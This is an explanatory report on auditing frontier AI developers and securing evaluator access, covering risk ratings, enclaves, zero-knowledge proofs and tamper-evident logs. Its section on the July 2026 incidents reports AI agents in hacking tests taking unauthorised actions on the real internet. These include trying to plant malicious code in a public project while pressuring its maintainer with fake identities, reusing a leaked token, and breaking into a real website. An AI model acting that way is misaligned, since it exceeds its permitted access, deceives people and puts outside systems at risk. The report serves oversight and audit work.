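The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on these risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. They identify seven security risks, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and access that stays open after the work ends. They rate how much each type of access adds to each risk.

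Permission to change a model's weights ranked as the most dangerous type of access. Queries ranked among the safest, but they still carry some risk because someone could use a model's answers to train a copy of it.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. To prevent theft, for example, a developer could let evaluators examine weights only in an environment that blocks copying, review a log of each session, and require evaluators by contract to destroy their data afterwards. Evaluators' passwords should expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that the industry agree on common terms for access, possibly AL1 to AL3, adopt shared security standards, and exchange information about incidents.

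The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. But one of its examples is a real leak that began with outside access. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak would have been much harder if the researchers had used the model on Meta's own servers.

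### The incidents of July 2026

Hurel and colleagues focused on people who steal, misuse or accidentally expose a model, and paid less attention to models that misbehave on their own. Two months after their report came out, two outside evaluators found that models had misbehaved in this way during tests.

On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems while testing whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

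In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026), and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

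AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier.

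The second evaluator, a security company called Irregular, had meant to keep its tests offline but left internet access on by mistake. One test involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found. The Record reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests, and that Irregular had not said how many there were in total.

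Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That could mean nine incidents or ninety, depending on how many simulations Irregular ran. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests, which leaves little time to check the setup or read the logs. The logs are also hard to monitor because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks suspicious.

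Neither evaluator reported a leak of a developer's secrets. The incidents are therefore a good reason to tighten control of evaluators' own test systems, but a weak reason to deny evaluators access to documents, logs or staff. AISI plans to set finer-grained limits on internet access and to monitor tests as they run. It also intends to have METR review the incident, which would make AISI an audited party.

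Access to a model without its safeguards carries risk, and an evaluator that asks for it should expect questions about how it will contain the model. OpenAI said it would review how it handles such requests. The review could speed up access if it leads to clear rules for safe testing, but if it leads to fewer approvals, evaluators will find it harder to tell what a model can do when its safeguards fail.

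### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Clean rooms and supervision protect secrets by controlling what people can do. Cryptography can sometimes let an auditor confirm a fact about a file without seeing the file.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight in a model gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash, or to recover a model's weights from its hash.

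Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, which has 64 characters and begins with 9f2c. An auditor can use it to confirm that the model it tests is the one that customers use:

1. The developer loads the weights into a system that both sides trust, and the system computes their hash. It matches the published one, so the auditor knows it has the right model.
2. The auditor runs its tests and publishes the results together with the hash.
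3. When the developer puts the model into service, a trusted system computes the hash again.
4. The auditor or a customer compares the new hash with the one in the audit report.

If the developer had changed a single weight from 0.513 to 0.514 after the audit, the model's new hash would not match the hash of the audited version, and anyone could see the mismatch. A check like this would have prevented confusion between the two versions of Llama 4.

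A developer could publish the hash of one model and answer queries with another, so besides the hash, the auditor needs either a computer that the developer can't tamper with or a proof that the answers came from the hashed weights.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It works as follows:

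1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key.
2. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running and which key it created. Both sides check the signature using the hardware maker's public key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and code. Neither side can read the other's files.
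4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the hashes, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. Another enclave runs the model for customers. It stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log, and sends a signed statement with each answer.

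Engineers call these signed statements attestations, but they come from hardware, unlike the attestations that a developer's managers give an evaluator.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours and cost $5.80. Without the enclave, the same number of tokens cost $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which produced 202 tokens a second. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, while using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip raised it about 22 times. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics chips that support enclaves.

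Compression creates another problem for the auditor, because the enclave can prove that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though other settings differed too.

An enclave also requires both sides to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack some designs. The prototype suits a fixed test with a single score, but it would be much less useful for an investigation like the Hugging Face inquiry, where the evaluators had to read transcripts and follow up on what they found.

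According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar arrangement on Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret, and nobody would have to trust a hardware maker. In outline, it works like this:

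1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash but suits this kind of mathematics.
2. The auditor sends a question. The developer runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The developer turns every step of the computation into equations and combines them into polynomials, which are expressions like 3x² + 2x + 1.
4. The auditor picks a random number, and the developer has to show that the polynomials give the right values at that point.
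5. The auditor checks the result against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

One random point is enough because two different polynomials whose highest power is d can have the same value at no more than d points. With d = 1,000 and 2⁶⁴ numbers to choose from, a false computation would pass with probability at most 1,000 / 2⁶⁴, less than one in 10¹⁶. Real systems repeat checks like this many times and add steps that hide the weights.

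These proofs have been too slow for large models, but they are getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, and found that a proof took over six minutes to produce but only 2.4 seconds to check. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, although part of the gain comes from a faster graphics chip. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time, which keeps each proof very small. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the method to training, so a developer could prove something about how it made a model.

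| System | Size tested | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion parameters | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | No |
| *NanoZK* | Single layers up to 768 values wide | About 6 seconds for one part of a layer, and longer for the other part as models grow | Yes |
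| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |

Hiding the weights need not make a system much slower. *Sable* reports that another system, FlashProve, does hide them and is about as fast per active parameter, on a much larger model.

A faster method checks only part of the computation. The developer commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the auditor's check about 12. However, the auditor sees some of the weights and gets no direct evidence about the rest of the computation.

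An auditor can also save time by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose a developer secretly uses a different model for 5% of an auditor's 10,000 test questions. The developer commits to all its answers, and the auditor then picks 100 at random and asks for proofs. The chance that none of the 100 came from the other model is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, *Sable*'s system would need 26 to 40 minutes to produce the 100 proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters. Proofs for a frontier model would probably take longer.

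The proof also covers the question, so it would expose the substituted answers that Goyal and colleagues' probes struggled to detect. It can't show whether the model answered as it did because it recognised a test.

### Missing records and tamper-evident logs

All these tools can prove that an item the developer supplied is unaltered, but they can't prove that the developer supplied every relevant item. If a developer hands over 980 of its 1,000 incident records, a hash can confirm that nobody has changed those 980, but the auditor won't know about the other 20. Likewise, a proof that customers are using the audited model doesn't show whether staff have a stronger model that customers can't use. An item can also be false from the start, as Wirecard's forged documents were, and its hash would still match.

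A tamper-evident log is a partial remedy, because it makes records hard to remove after someone has entered them. Each entry has a hash that covers both the new record and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash formula and n is the number of the entry. Suppose a developer logs incidents as they happen and sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening. The hash doesn't reveal what the incidents were. At the end of the year, the developer deletes entry 412 from a log of 1,000. Every hash from entry 413 onward depended, directly or indirectly, on the deleted entry. If the developer recalculates those hashes, the final one no longer matches the one the auditor holds. If the developer leaves them unchanged, the hash of entry 413 doesn't match a log in which it follows entry 411.

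Either way, the auditor knows something is missing and can ask for it. If the developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume the worst, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model.

The log won't reveal an incident that nobody records, and a developer could keep a second log without telling the auditor. The developer can also change the day's entries until it sends the evening's hash. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. Regular hashes sent to METR would have exposed changes to older messages, but not a message that was false when an agent wrote it.

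Automatic logging helps because it leaves fewer entries to someone's discretion. A log of incidents needs no new technology, but logging a company's entire computing infrastructure, as AAL-4 requires, is much harder. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today.

Another proposal is compute accounting, which compares the work in a developer's records with the computing power it had available. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the recorded training runs, tests and customer use add up to 6.8 million, then 400,000 chip-hours are unexplained, enough to run about 550 chips for the whole 30 days. This wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden a training run, since chips also sit idle and jobs fail, but it would give the auditor a reason to ask about the gap. The figure for available chip-hours is much better evidence if it comes from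 someone other than the developer, such as a company that rents out the chips.

Compute accounting works best for large training runs. It would probably miss a one-hour test that the developer repeated until it got a good result, and it can't detect a warning that an engineer gave in a meeting. To find omissions like these, an auditor still depends on people who know what happened, which is why Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels and rewards for employees who report them.
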